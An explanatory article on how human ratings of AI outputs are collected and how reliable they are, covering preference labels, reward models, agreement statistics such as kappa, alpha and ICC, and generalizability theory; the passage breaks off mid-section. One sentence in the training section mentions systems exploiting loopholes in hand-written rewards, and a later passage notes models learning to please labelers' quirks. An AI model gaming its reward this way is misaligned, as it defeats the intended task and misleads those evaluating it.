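# The reliability of human ratings of AI outputs, and what rater confidence says about it

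## How people rate AI outputs and what the ratings are used for

People rate AI outputs by judging, for example, how good an answer is, which of two answers is better, or whether a summary leaves something out. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect these ratings in large numbers. They use them to train and rank models, and to check the automated systems that now do much of the rating.

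Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "I take warfarin and I've had a headache since this morning. Can I take ibuprofen?" Warfarin slows blood clotting, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding. Answer A, which is four sentences long, advises against ibuprofen, names paracetamol as the usual alternative, and tells the person to get emergency help if the headache came on suddenly or after a knock to the head. Answer B fills a page, with headings. It covers dehydration, sleep and screen time, calls ibuprofen a good choice for most headaches, and mentions in its last paragraph that people on blood thinners should ask a doctor first. A rater sees both answers without the models' names and has to say which is better. The prompt, the two answers and the question to the rater make up one item.

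### One rating session

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public NVIDIA dataset of over 40,000 rated pairs and includes the instructions given to raters. Raters were told to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so they would have skipped the warfarin question. A medical project would drop that rule and recruit clinicians, but the other steps would still apply.

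The rater first decides whether to rate the item at all. If the prompt contains personal data, for example, or requires the model to open a web page it cannot reach, the rater ticks a flag and the task ends. Otherwise the rater scores the two answers separately from 1 to 5 on five scales: how correct and complete the answer is, how coherent and clear it is, how simple or complex its language is, how brief or wordy it is, and how helpful it is overall. The rater can also tick boxes such as "Key information is missing". The rater then writes 50 to 250 words justifying each helpfulness score, without mentioning the other answer.

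The rater then compares the two answers and either picks one of six grades, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) with no zero, or declares that neither answer is valid. The rater explains the choice in 10 to 50 words. Raters may search the web for facts but may not consult an AI tool.

Three to five people rate each item independently. To produce the label, Wang and colleagues take the three ratings that are closest together, average them and round the result. They discard the item if those three ratings differ by more than two points. If five raters give the warfarin pair −2, −2, −1, +1 and +2, the three kept ratings average −1.67 and the label becomes −2, meaning A is better. The label does not reflect the two ratings that favored B. Wang and colleagues attribute the high agreement they report partly to this filtering and partly to strict recruitment,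 so the agreement is only among the ratings they kept.

### Formats and raters

The six-grade choice is a graded preference. In a plain pairwise comparison, raters choose only which answer is better. With single scores, they rate one answer at a time and must decide for themselves what each score means. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians used single scores from 1 to 5 to rate four chatbots' answers to 222 patient questions. Claude averaged 4.02, Gemini 3.81, GPT-4o 3.75 and Llama 3.38, and only Llama's gap from the others was statistically significant.

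A rubric breaks the judgement into listed criteria. For the warfarin question, it might award points for advising against ibuprofen and for naming an alternative, and deduct points for an unsafe dose. Some projects combine formats. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), raters of healthcare chatbots first marked each answer Yes, Somewhat or No on four qualities, including accuracy. They then chose between pairs of answers by personal preference and explained each choice aloud. A rater could prefer one answer but judge the other more accurate.

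Raters range from anonymous crowd workers to senior professionals. Early public datasets relied on crowd workers or volunteers, with few quality checks. Wang and colleagues used more than 6,400 contractors in 77 countries and regions, and required a relevant degree for science items and work experience for programming items. Medical studies recruit doctors. *MedSonor* (2026) presents a medical language model that works with clinical audio and compares it with six other models. Six physicians each made 120 comparisons in about an hour and a half, or about 45 seconds per comparison. Ordinary users also act as raters when they click thumbs up or thumbs down under an answer.

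### Rubrics against comparisons

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgmentBench* that projects rarely justify their choice of rating format. They had 51 lawyers judge AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, using a rubric on some tasks and pairwise comparison on others. Legal work such as a client memo has no answer key, so they created one by prompting Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for an excellent, a good and an intermediate version of each piece. They then checked which method ranked the versions in that order.

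Scoring with a rubric took a median of 4.73 minutes, while making a comparison took 1.92 minutes. Single comparisons favoured the version meant to be better 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance would give 50%. Pooling the lawyers' judgements on each task widened the gap. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. Pooling helps when individual errors are independent and most votes are correct. It cannot fix a rubric whose criteria fail to separate the versions, and both versions earned the same points on about three quarters of criterion-level comparisons.

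Length complicates the result, because the better version was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original pairs. Twelve of the lawyers rejudged 300 pairs after the team had regenerated the weaker version to be longer than the excellent one, and the excellent version's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps the excellent version as much as being shorter hurts it, about 66% of its original advantage over chance is associated with length, and its win rate at equal length would be about 57%. Longer legal work may be better, and regenerating a text can change more than its length. Even so, the advantage of comparisons over rubrics looks much less secure than 0.908 against 0.150 suggests. The order treated as correct was also only the one the prompts had asked for. Rubrics still have the clear advantage of recording why an output scored as it did.

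### Training, ranking and checking

Reinforcement learning trains a system to earn a high reward, and somebody normally has to specify what earns it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes systems that exploit loopholes in a hand-written reward without doing the intended task. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the reward from people's judgements instead. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls preference data a proxy signal for something nobody can write as a precise formula.

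The usual route from votes to numbers is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each answer a score $r$. The probability that A beats B is then a logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Labels become a reward in three steps:

1. A rater prefers A to B for prompt $x$, and the developer stores $(x, A, B)$ with the winner first.
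2. A reward model, a network that turns a prompt and an answer into one number $r$, gives that outcome the probability $\sigma(r(x,A) - r(x,B))$.
3. Training adjusts the network to make $-\log \sigma(r(x,A) - r(x,B))$, summed over all stored comparisons, as small as possible.

If the network scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.4, the difference is 0.8, which gives a predicted probability of 0.69 that a rater prefers A. The loss is 0.37 if the rater's label favours A and 1.17 if it favours B. Training adjusts the scores to lower the total loss across all labels. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

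Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. A gap of 0.8 corresponds to A getting 69 votes in 100. The gap measures how lopsided the vote is, not how much better A is, so if every rater finds A very slightly better, the fitted gap keeps growing. The score also blends many factors, and the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, along with the rater's culture and the interface.

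Evaluations commonly report a win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins. Interpreting it requires knowing the opponents, how ties are counted, and how many options were compared at once. *MedSonor* counts a tie as half a win, while *Doctor-R1* (2025) leaves ties out, so 30 wins, 60 ties and 10 losses would give a win rate of 60% under the first rule and 75% under the second. In *SymptomAI* (2026), clinicians ranked an AI system's list of possible diagnoses against two lists by other clinicians. They put the AI's list first in over half of 517 cases, compared with the third expected by chance.

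Language models now make many of these comparisons themselves. *ConRub-Med* (2026) has a model compare two medical answers twice, with the order swapped, and accepts a preference only if the same answer wins both times. This filters out preferences that change with the order of the answers, but it can't detect a model that consistently picks the longer answer. Human judgements are still needed to check whether a model's preferences match people's, since a second model may have the same faults as the first.

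A model can agree with human raters without judging quality well. In *JudgmentBench*, the quality orderings from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a correlation of 0.375 with the lawyers' orderings based on comparisons, while those from the smaller GPT-5.4-mini had a correlation of 0.611. But surface features such as word count and headings predicted the smaller model's choices better than the larger model's, so it may match the lawyers more closely partly because it responds to the same cues.

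The human ratings used to check automated graders can also be inconsistent. In HealthBench, a medical test set, physicians mark whether an answer meets a criterion, and the test's makers check an automated grader against those marks. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Agreement between two physicians and agreement between physician and model both ranged from 55% to 75%.

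### Reliability, validity and accuracy

Reliability is how consistent ratings would be if the same or other people rated the same items again. The six *MedSonor* physicians agreed unanimously on only 4 of the 18 comparisons they all judged. Validity is how well ratings measure what they are meant to measure. Accuracy is the share of ratings that are correct, which requires a correct answer to compare them with.

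Ratings can be reliable and still invalid. Suppose Answer A is safer for someone on warfarin, but ten raters all choose Answer B because it looks thorough, and choose it again a month later. Their ratings are perfectly reliable but wrong about which answer is safer.

Clinicians show a milder form of the problem. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians chose between two medical answers and scored both for harmlessness. In 46% of votes, they rated the chosen answer no safer than the rejected one. The chosen answer scored lower in only 4% of votes. In the other 42%, the two answers scored the same, so the clinicians chose on other grounds. Those preferences may be sensible, but they carry no information about safety, and collecting more of them would not add any.

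Other items have no single correct answer. If both answers in the warfarin pair ruled out ibuprofen, but one sent the person to hospital now and the other suggested paracetamol and a call to the clinic in the morning, the better advice would depend on the person's age, whether they had fallen, and how bad the headache was. The prompt gives none of this, so two competent doctors can make different assumptions and disagree without either making a mistake. Neither answer can be called more accurate until somebody supplies the facts or decides how cautious a good answer should be. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of physician disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. But the missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest was specific to the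 individual case.

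## Agreement between raters and consistency within one rater

When an item has no answer key, the usual substitute is a second opinion. If other people rate the same output and give it the same label, a developer has some ground for treating the label as more than one person's whim. The simplest measure is percent agreement:

$$P_o = \frac{\text{items that both raters label alike}}{\text{all items they both rate}}$$

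Percent agreement, the share of items that two raters label the same way, works for any task with a short list of labels, and anyone can understand it. But raters also agree by chance. Two people who toss coins to choose between two answers will agree about half the time, and raters who both mark almost everything "safe" will agree almost always, even if neither has read the outputs.

### Agreement beyond chance

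Jacob Cohen's kappa, from 1960, subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach if they handed out labels at their usual rates without looking at the items. It suits two raters who sort the same items into unordered categories:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$$

Here $p_{1c}$ and $p_{2c}$ are the shares of items that the first and second raters label $c$. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

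Suppose two raters label 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe and agree on 90 of them. If each rater calls 50 answers safe, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. In a second batch of 100, each rater calls 90 answers safe, and they again agree on 90 answers (85 safe and 5 unsafe). Chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa falls to 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44 even though the raters agree just as often.

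Statisticians disagree about what to conclude from that drop. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, notes that it is commonly called the "kappa paradox" and lists coefficients that behave differently. People who distrust kappa here point out that a rater may call 90% of answers safe because 90% are safe, in which case treating that rate as a guessing habit subtracts far too much for chance agreement. For two labels, Kilem Gwet's AC1 replaces the chance term with $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average share of "safe" labels. An older coefficient, Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S, calculates chance agreement as if all labels were equally likely.

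| Measure | 50% safe | 90% safe |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Bennett's S | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Chance that the other rater confirms an "unsafe" label | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The last row supports using kappa. In the lopsided batch, the other rater disagrees with half of each rater's "unsafe" labels. If the goal is to catch unsafe answers, these raters are less dependable than the pair with the balanced batch, yet their AC1 is higher. A team that only wants to know how often a second rater would change a label can use the raw disagreement rate, which is 10% in both batches. The choice of coefficient therefore depends on what the labels are for, and the full two-by-two table of counts is more informative than any coefficient. Kappa can also change a lot with a single answer when one label is rare. If both raters had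 labelled one of the split answers "unsafe", kappa would have risen from 0.44 to 0.52 in the lopsided batch, but only from 0.80 to 0.82 in the balanced one.

### Graded labels, missing ratings and scores

Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, which wastes information when labels have an order. A rater who finds answer A slightly better is closer to one who finds it much better than to one who prefers B. Weighted kappa gives each kind of disagreement a cost:

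$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of items that got grade $i$ from one rater and $j$ from the other, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. The penalty $w_{ij}$ is 0 when the grades match. It is proportional to the distance between grades under linear weights, and to the square of that distance under quadratic weights. On a five-grade scale from "A much better" to "B much better", a complete reversal therefore gets 16 times the penalty of a one-step difference under quadratic weights.

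Rating projects seldom have two people who label everything. Krippendorff's alpha copes with any number of raters and with gaps in the data, and it covers categories, ordered grades and numerical scores:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between two ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance between two ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. The distance is 0 or 1 for categories and usually the squared difference for numerical scores. In the lopsided safety batch, $D_o$ is 0.10 and $D_e$ is 0.181, so alpha is 0.45. With two raters and plain categories, alpha pools both raters' labels before calculating chance agreement, so in large samples it approaches an older coefficient, Scott's pi, and differs from Cohen's kappa when the raters use the labels at different rates. James, however, describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa for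 two raters and plain categories.

Alpha can fall far below raw agreement. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) studied how papers in natural language processing (NLP) describe the people who label their data. Human coders recorded whether each paper gave the labelers' country of origin. On 71 labeling tasks the coders agreed 88.7% of the time, but alpha was −0.052. Kunilovskaya and colleagues attribute the low alpha to the scarcity of positive cases and warn against reading it as real disagreement. However, with two coders per task, these two figures are possible together only if the coders disagreed on eight tasks and never both answered yes. They therefore agreed only that the country was missing, and there is no evidence that they could agree on what counts as giving it.

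For scores on a scale, such as 1 to 100, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC). Write the score that rater $j$ gives item $i$ as an overall mean, plus the item's own level, plus the rater's severity, plus whatever is left over. Each part has a variance, and the ICC is the item part's share of the total:

$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

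In ICC(2,1), the "2" means that the raters are a random sample from a larger pool and every rater scores every item, and the "1" means that the figure describes one rater's score. ICC(3,1) leaves out $\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}$, so it ignores differences in rater severity, which have their own statistical models. If one rater scores three answers 2, 3 and 4 and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, ICC(3,1) is 1, while ICC(2,1) is 0.67. This constant gap doesn't matter to a project that only ranks answers scored by the same raters, but it does matter to one that discards everything below 3, because the choice of rater decides whether the weakest answer is kept. When each item goes to a different random set of raters, severity can't be separated from the remaining noise, and ICC(1,1) is the appropriate form.

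The ICC also depends on which items people rate, because item variance is in the numerator. Raters who make the same errors on both sets will get a low ICC if the answers are nearly identical and a high one if the answers vary widely. The lopsided safety batch had the same problem, but with labels instead of scores.

### One rater or the average of several

Training labels often combine several people's ratings, and the combination is more reliable than any one of them. Suppose each rating equals the item's level plus an error, with the errors independent and equally large on average. The reliability of one rating is then

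$$\rho_1 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Averaging $k$ ratings leaves the item's level alone and divides the error variance by $k$:

$$\rho_k = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}/k}$$

Set the total variance of one rating to 1, so that $\sigma^2_{\text{item}} = \rho_1$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{error}} = 1 - \rho_1$, and multiply top and bottom by $k$. The result is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

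$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\rho_1}$$

If one rater has a reliability of 0.30, the average of five raters' scores has a reliability of 5 × 0.30 / (1 + 4 × 0.30) = 1.5 / 2.2, or about 0.68. Averaging ten raters gives 0.81, and reaching 0.90 requires 21. A published reliability means little unless the reader knows whether it is for one rater or for the average, since 0.30 and 0.68 can describe the same people doing the same work.

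Votes on pairs behave similarly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI paper on training models to write summaries, found that taking the most common choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If everyone, researchers included, independently picks the better summary with probability $p$, two people agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. An agreement rate of 72% then means that $p$ is about 0.83, and a majority of three should agree with a researcher about 78% of the time. The observed 77% is close to that, though this simple model ignores differences in difficulty between pairs.

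The formula holds only for independent errors, since errors that all raters share don't cancel in the average. It also doesn't cover labels built only from the ratings closest to each other, as in HelpSteer3-Preference.

### The same rater on another day

Test-retest consistency is the extent to which one rater gives the same item the same rating on different occasions. It is calculated with the same formulas as agreement between raters, with the first and second sessions in place of two raters. The sessions have to be far enough apart for the rater to forget the earlier ratings, which should be hidden during the second session.

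*LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024) had one person and OpenAI's GPT-4o each sort the same news texts by topic twice, with the earlier labels hidden. Alpha between the two rounds was about 0.80 for the person and 0.93 for the model. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single expert labeled the grammar of medieval Latin documents, whose stock phrases recur weeks or months apart. Across 286 repeated words, the expert's choices matched 99.3% of the time for part of speech and 100% of the time for the word each one attached to. The expert, who is also the paper's author, calls these figures an upper bound because repeated formulas are the easiest to label consistently. The expert also notes that the figures can't show whether a second expert would have made the same choices.

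Two raters can each be perfectly consistent and still never agree. If one always prefers the shorter answer and the other always prefers the longer one, each will make the same choices when retested, but they will disagree on every pair.

Raters can agree closely with each other while being inconsistent with themselves only if something changes all their choices together. Suppose every rater favors whichever answer comes second. If B comes second on Monday, they all choose B. If the order is swapped on Friday, they all choose A. Agreement is 100% on both days, but no rater makes the same choice twice. A rewritten instruction or a news story that everyone has just read can have a milder effect of the same kind. Without a shared influence, high agreement requires each rater to be fairly consistent, because raters whose choices vary independently can't keep matching each other.

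Measuring both agreement between raters and consistency within one rater helps show whether raters disagree because of lasting differences in opinion or momentary noise. In one project, for example, 30% of the variance in ratings might come from differences between items that all raters perceive, 40% from each rater's lasting personal view of particular items, and 30% from momentary noise. Two raters' scores would then correlate at 0.30, and one rater's scores on two days would correlate at 0.70. In a second project, if lasting personal views accounted for only 5% of the variance and noise for 65%, two raters' scores would still correlate at 0.30, but one rater's scores on two days would correlate at only 0.35. The raters in the first project have different tastes, while those in the second are close to guessing. Averaging over more raters per item would reduce the noise in both projects,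 but in the first it would also hide real differences between people.

### Measured agreement on AI outputs

People still quote figures from the first large preference projects. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported that its authors agreed with hired labelers 38% of the time on the sentiment of a text and 46% on summaries. Those raters picked the best of four options, so chance agreement was 25%, and the figures aren't comparable with later ones from two-way choices. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on one set of summary pairs, while the researchers, who had designed the task, agreed with each other 73% of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

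*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, reports that the labelers who produced the model's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same suppliers, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening did not visibly raise agreement. When the two options are equally popular, 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.46, and 77% to 0.54.

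Later raters have not agreed more often. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, used only raters who had judged at least nine of ten easy pairs correctly, and 16 of the 50 candidates joined the final group. On average, a rater agreed with the others 67.0% of the time, and the rate ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven kinds of task.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined disagreement between raters using the individual ratings from two public datasets. MultiPref has four raters for each of 10,000 pairs of answers, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of 12,000. MultiPref's raters compared the answers directly. HelpSteer2's raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the team took the difference in scores as the preference. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.268 on MultiPref and 0.389 on HelpSteer2, which is low for a measure that gives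 partial credit for near misses. The raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where no rater had more than a slight preference.

The team then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes into ten types under four headings. A pair could have several causes.

| Heading | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
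|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
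| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Factual mistakes or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, and that developers are wrong to treat it as noise. The table makes this plausible, since errors are a cause in at most a quarter of disputed pairs, but it doesn't prove it. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts and sampled only disputed pairs. Two chatbot answers usually differ in length whether or not raters disagree about them, so a difference in length may not be the reason for a disagreement. Classifying the causes also takes judgement, and when three of the researchers classified the same pairs, their kappa was 0.59 on one dataset and 0.58 on the other. Most importantly, nobody asked the raters to judge the same pairs again, so a person who prefers the long answer today and the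 short one next week would appear in the table as having a preference about length.

Common methods of scoring AI outputs don't capture disagreement between raters. An AI judge declared a winner on 73.8% of the disputed MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of the pairs where raters agreed. On HelpSteer2, it did so on 57.3% of disputed pairs and 64.6% of agreed ones. Reward models that give each answer a single score were, in effect, slightly worse than a coin toss at identifying which of two pairs was disputed. Models that Zhang and colleagues trained to predict a whole spread of ratings were right about 58% to 65% of the time, so some of the disagreement is predictable from the text, though much of it isn't.

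*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) measured reliability with intraclass correlations, which preference studies rarely use. The team drew 100 prompts, with two answers each, from PRISM, a collection of people's live conversations with chatbots. Researchers have also used PRISM to study test-retest consistency. One group of raters read the answers, and another heard them in a synthetic voice. The 94 raters who remained after an attention check scored the answers on a hidden 1-to-100 scale. Each answer got about nine ratings as text and about nine as speech.

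| | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, ICC(2,1) | 0.241 | 0.312 |
| Average of about nine, ICC(2,k) | 0.738 | 0.806 |

The differences between text and audio could be due to chance. The second row is calculated from the first with the Spearman-Brown formula, which also predicts that averaged ratings would reach a reliability of 0.50 with three raters for audio and four for text. Under the thresholds the team adopted (0.50 for moderate, 0.75 for good), a single rater's reliability was poor for both text and audio. These labels are conventions, and James notes that researchers dispute the cut-offs. James recommends reporting confidence intervals, and the interval for a single text rater here was 0.170 to 0.299.

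The study also shows how much the ICC depends on which items are rated. For one text rater, it fell from 0.241 to 0.147 on a subset of 30 prompts and to 0.085 on another subset of 30. It was 0.032 in a follow-up with audio, where raters also heard the earlier conversation in a single voice. Many of those raters gave nearly every item the same score, so the ICC was low because there was almost no variance between items, not because the raters contradicted each other.

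The averages look less reliable when they are used to pick the better of two answers. When Broukhim and colleagues took the higher-scoring answer for each prompt, the text group and the audio group chose the same winner on only 53 of 100 prompts, about what coin tosses would give. Part of this disagreement may be noise. The ICC covers all 200 answers, so differences between prompts help to raise it, and telling apart two answers to the same prompt is harder. But the effect of hearing answers instead of reading them also varied between prompts by more than chance would explain. The two groups were apparently judging slightly different things, even though each was fairly reliable on its own.

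### How often researchers report agreement

Many published ratings come with no agreement figure. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 human labeling and rating tasks from 1,603 papers at major NLP conferences and in a journal. No agreement measure was reported for 502 of the 766 tasks from 2018 to 2021 (66%) and 1,103 of the 1,901 tasks from 2022 to 2025 (58%).

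These shares overstate the neglect somewhat because they include tasks with a single rater, where there is no agreement to measure. But the team selected papers whose titles or abstracts mention human annotation or evaluation, and such papers probably document it better than most. Gemini extracted the data, and its answers on whether and how a paper measured agreement matched the team's final coding 84% of the time. Papers provided less documentation overall for human evaluations of a model's output than for tasks that built a dataset, even though a paper's main claim often rests on such an evaluation.

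### Agreement on a shared mistake

A mistake that all raters make, like choosing the unsafe warfarin answer because it looks thorough, raises agreement, and the formulas count it as part of the item's own level. Suppose that 20% of the variance in single ratings reflects real quality, 10% reflects a liking for long answers that all raters share, and 70% is individual error. The reliability is 0.30 for one rater and 0.68 for five, exactly as before. With hundreds of raters it approaches 1, but a third of the variance in their average ratings still comes from the shared liking for length. Broukhim and colleagues found that longer answers earned higher scores in both text and audio. Those higher scores are a mistake if the extra length didn't help anyone, but we can't tell from the ratings alone whether it did.

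The tools that raters use can also cause shared mistakes. Linguists often label sentences by correcting the output of a parser, a program that analyses grammar, and a tired or trusting annotator leaves its guesses in place. Two annotators who do this agree partly because both accepted the parser's guesses. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) removed this influence by having people annotate 300 newspaper sentences from scratch. Agreement was relatively low, below the 97% accuracy reported for years for automatic taggers on the standard version of such data. The Latin expert's near-perfect consistency may partly reflect the same influence, if the software offered the same suggestion each time a phrase reappeared.

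*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of labelers whose ratings trained it. Their approval shows that the model has learned to please them, including through any quirks in how they label. A new group of raters with the same quirks would also approve, so high agreement between the two groups would not rule out this problem.

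## Rater severity, drift and differing readings of the question

A developer can't tell from low agreement between raters alone what to fix. If some raters are stricter than others, a statistical correction may be enough. If they understand the question differently, the instructions need rewriting, and if their ratings are mostly noise, the project needs more ratings. Psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and attitudes, has methods for separating these causes, most of which come from educational testing and essay marking.

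### Dividing up the variance

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book, starts from the same split as the intraclass correlation but divides what is left over into two parts. When rater $j$ scores output $n$, the score is

$$X_{nj} = \mu + a_n + b_j + (ab)_{nj} + e_{nj}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_n$ is the output's level, and $b_j$ is the rater's generosity, which is negative for a severe rater. The interaction, $(ab)_{nj}$, is that rater's particular liking or dislike for that output, and $e_{nj}$ covers everything else, such as a lapse of attention.

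Suppose three raters score four chatbot answers from 1 to 7:

| Answer | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

A researcher first calculates a "mean square" for each source of variation:

1. For answers, the squared distances of the row averages from 4 add up to 10. Multiplying by three raters and dividing by 3 (the number of answers minus one) gives 10.
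2. For raters, the squared distances of the column averages from 4 add up to 2. Multiplying by four answers and dividing by 2 gives 4.
3. For the rest, the researcher predicts each score from its row and column. Rater 3 scores one point below average, so the prediction for answer A is 5, and the actual 4 is one point off. Eight of the twelve scores are one point off, and dividing 8 by 6 (3 × 2) gives 1.33.

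The first two mean squares also contain some of the leftover variation. *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) gives formulas that remove it. The variance is then (10 − 1.33) / 3 = 2.89 for answers, (4 − 1.33) / 4 = 0.67 for raters and 1.33 for the rest, or 59%, 14% and 27% of the total. Twelve scores are far too few for firm estimates, but the calculation is the same for larger samples. The last 27% combines the interaction with the remainder, and the researcher can separate them only by having the raters score the answers again.

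For ranking these answers, one rater has a reliability of 2.89 / (2.89 + 1.33) = 0.68, and the average of six raters has 0.93. When the answers are judged against a fixed cut-off, the raters' severity also matters, and the reliabilities fall to 0.59 and 0.90.

Developers usually want to compare chatbots, not single answers, and they can then add either raters or prompts. Brennan works through an equivalent case in which raters mark people's essays on set prompts. With chatbots in place of the writers, the variance is 0.25 for overall quality, 0.15 for chatbots doing better on some prompts than on others, 0.04 for raters' leanings toward particular chatbots, and 0.12 for the rest. With $t$ prompts and $r$ raters who score everything, the reliability of the ranking is

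$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.15/t + 0.04/r + 0.12/(tr)}$$

Four ratings per chatbot give a reliability of 0.57 if four raters judge one prompt, 0.67 if two raters judge two prompts, and 0.70 if one rater judges four prompts. Adding prompts improves reliability more than adding raters here because the chatbots' ranking changes more between prompts than between raters.

Differences between raters can account for more of the variance in ratings than differences between the people being rated. *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments* analyzed ratings of 299 students in clinical training and attributed 23% of the variance to the students, 59% to the raters and 18% to the occasion. A single rating had a reliability of 0.24. A similar calculation gives 0.28 for three ratings from one rater and 0.49 for one rating from each of three raters. The share of variance due to raters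 may differ between tasks, even when the raters are similar. In *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, crowd workers judged people's creative ideas, and raters accounted for 27% of the variance on one type of task and 57% on another.

Raters also carry their habits from item to item, so a study plan that ignores those habits can include too few raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) calculated how many raters per item a statistical test needs. For one measure on DICES, a dataset of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, the best number rose from 40 to 100 once the calculation accounted for each rater's behavior across items.

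What counts as error depends on what the developer wants to know. In Brennan's example, three prompts and two raters give a reliability of 0.74. If the chatbot will only ever be given those three prompts, its strengths on particular prompts count as part of its quality rather than as error, and the reliability rises to 0.88.

### How severity can reverse a ranking

Differences in rater severity don't distort a ranking when every rater scores every output, but large projects seldom work that way. Suppose a lenient rater accepts 82 of 100 answers from chatbot A, while a severe rater accepts 50 of 100 from chatbot B. Both raters also judge the same 100 answers from chatbot C, and the lenient rater accepts 73 while the severe rater accepts only 27. A's higher acceptance rate may therefore reflect its rater's leniency rather than better answers.

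The many-facet Rasch model uses this overlap to separate the raters from the chatbots. It belongs to item response theory, a family of models that predict each response from properties of the people and questions involved. Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, devised the original for tests, and John Michael Linacre's 1989 version added raters. For output $n$, rater $j$ and grade $k$:

$$\ln \frac{P_{njk}}{P_{nj(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \rho_j - \tau_k$$

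The left side is the log-odds that the rater gives grade $k$ rather than the grade just below. $\theta_n$ is the output's quality, $\rho_j$ is the rater's severity, and the threshold $\tau_k$ is how hard it is to get from the grade below to grade $k$. If raters score several criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, the model subtracts another term for how hard it is to score well on each. All terms are in logits.

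Take an output with a quality of 1 and a four-grade scale with thresholds of −1, 0 and 1. A difference of one logit in severity changes the likely grades as follows:

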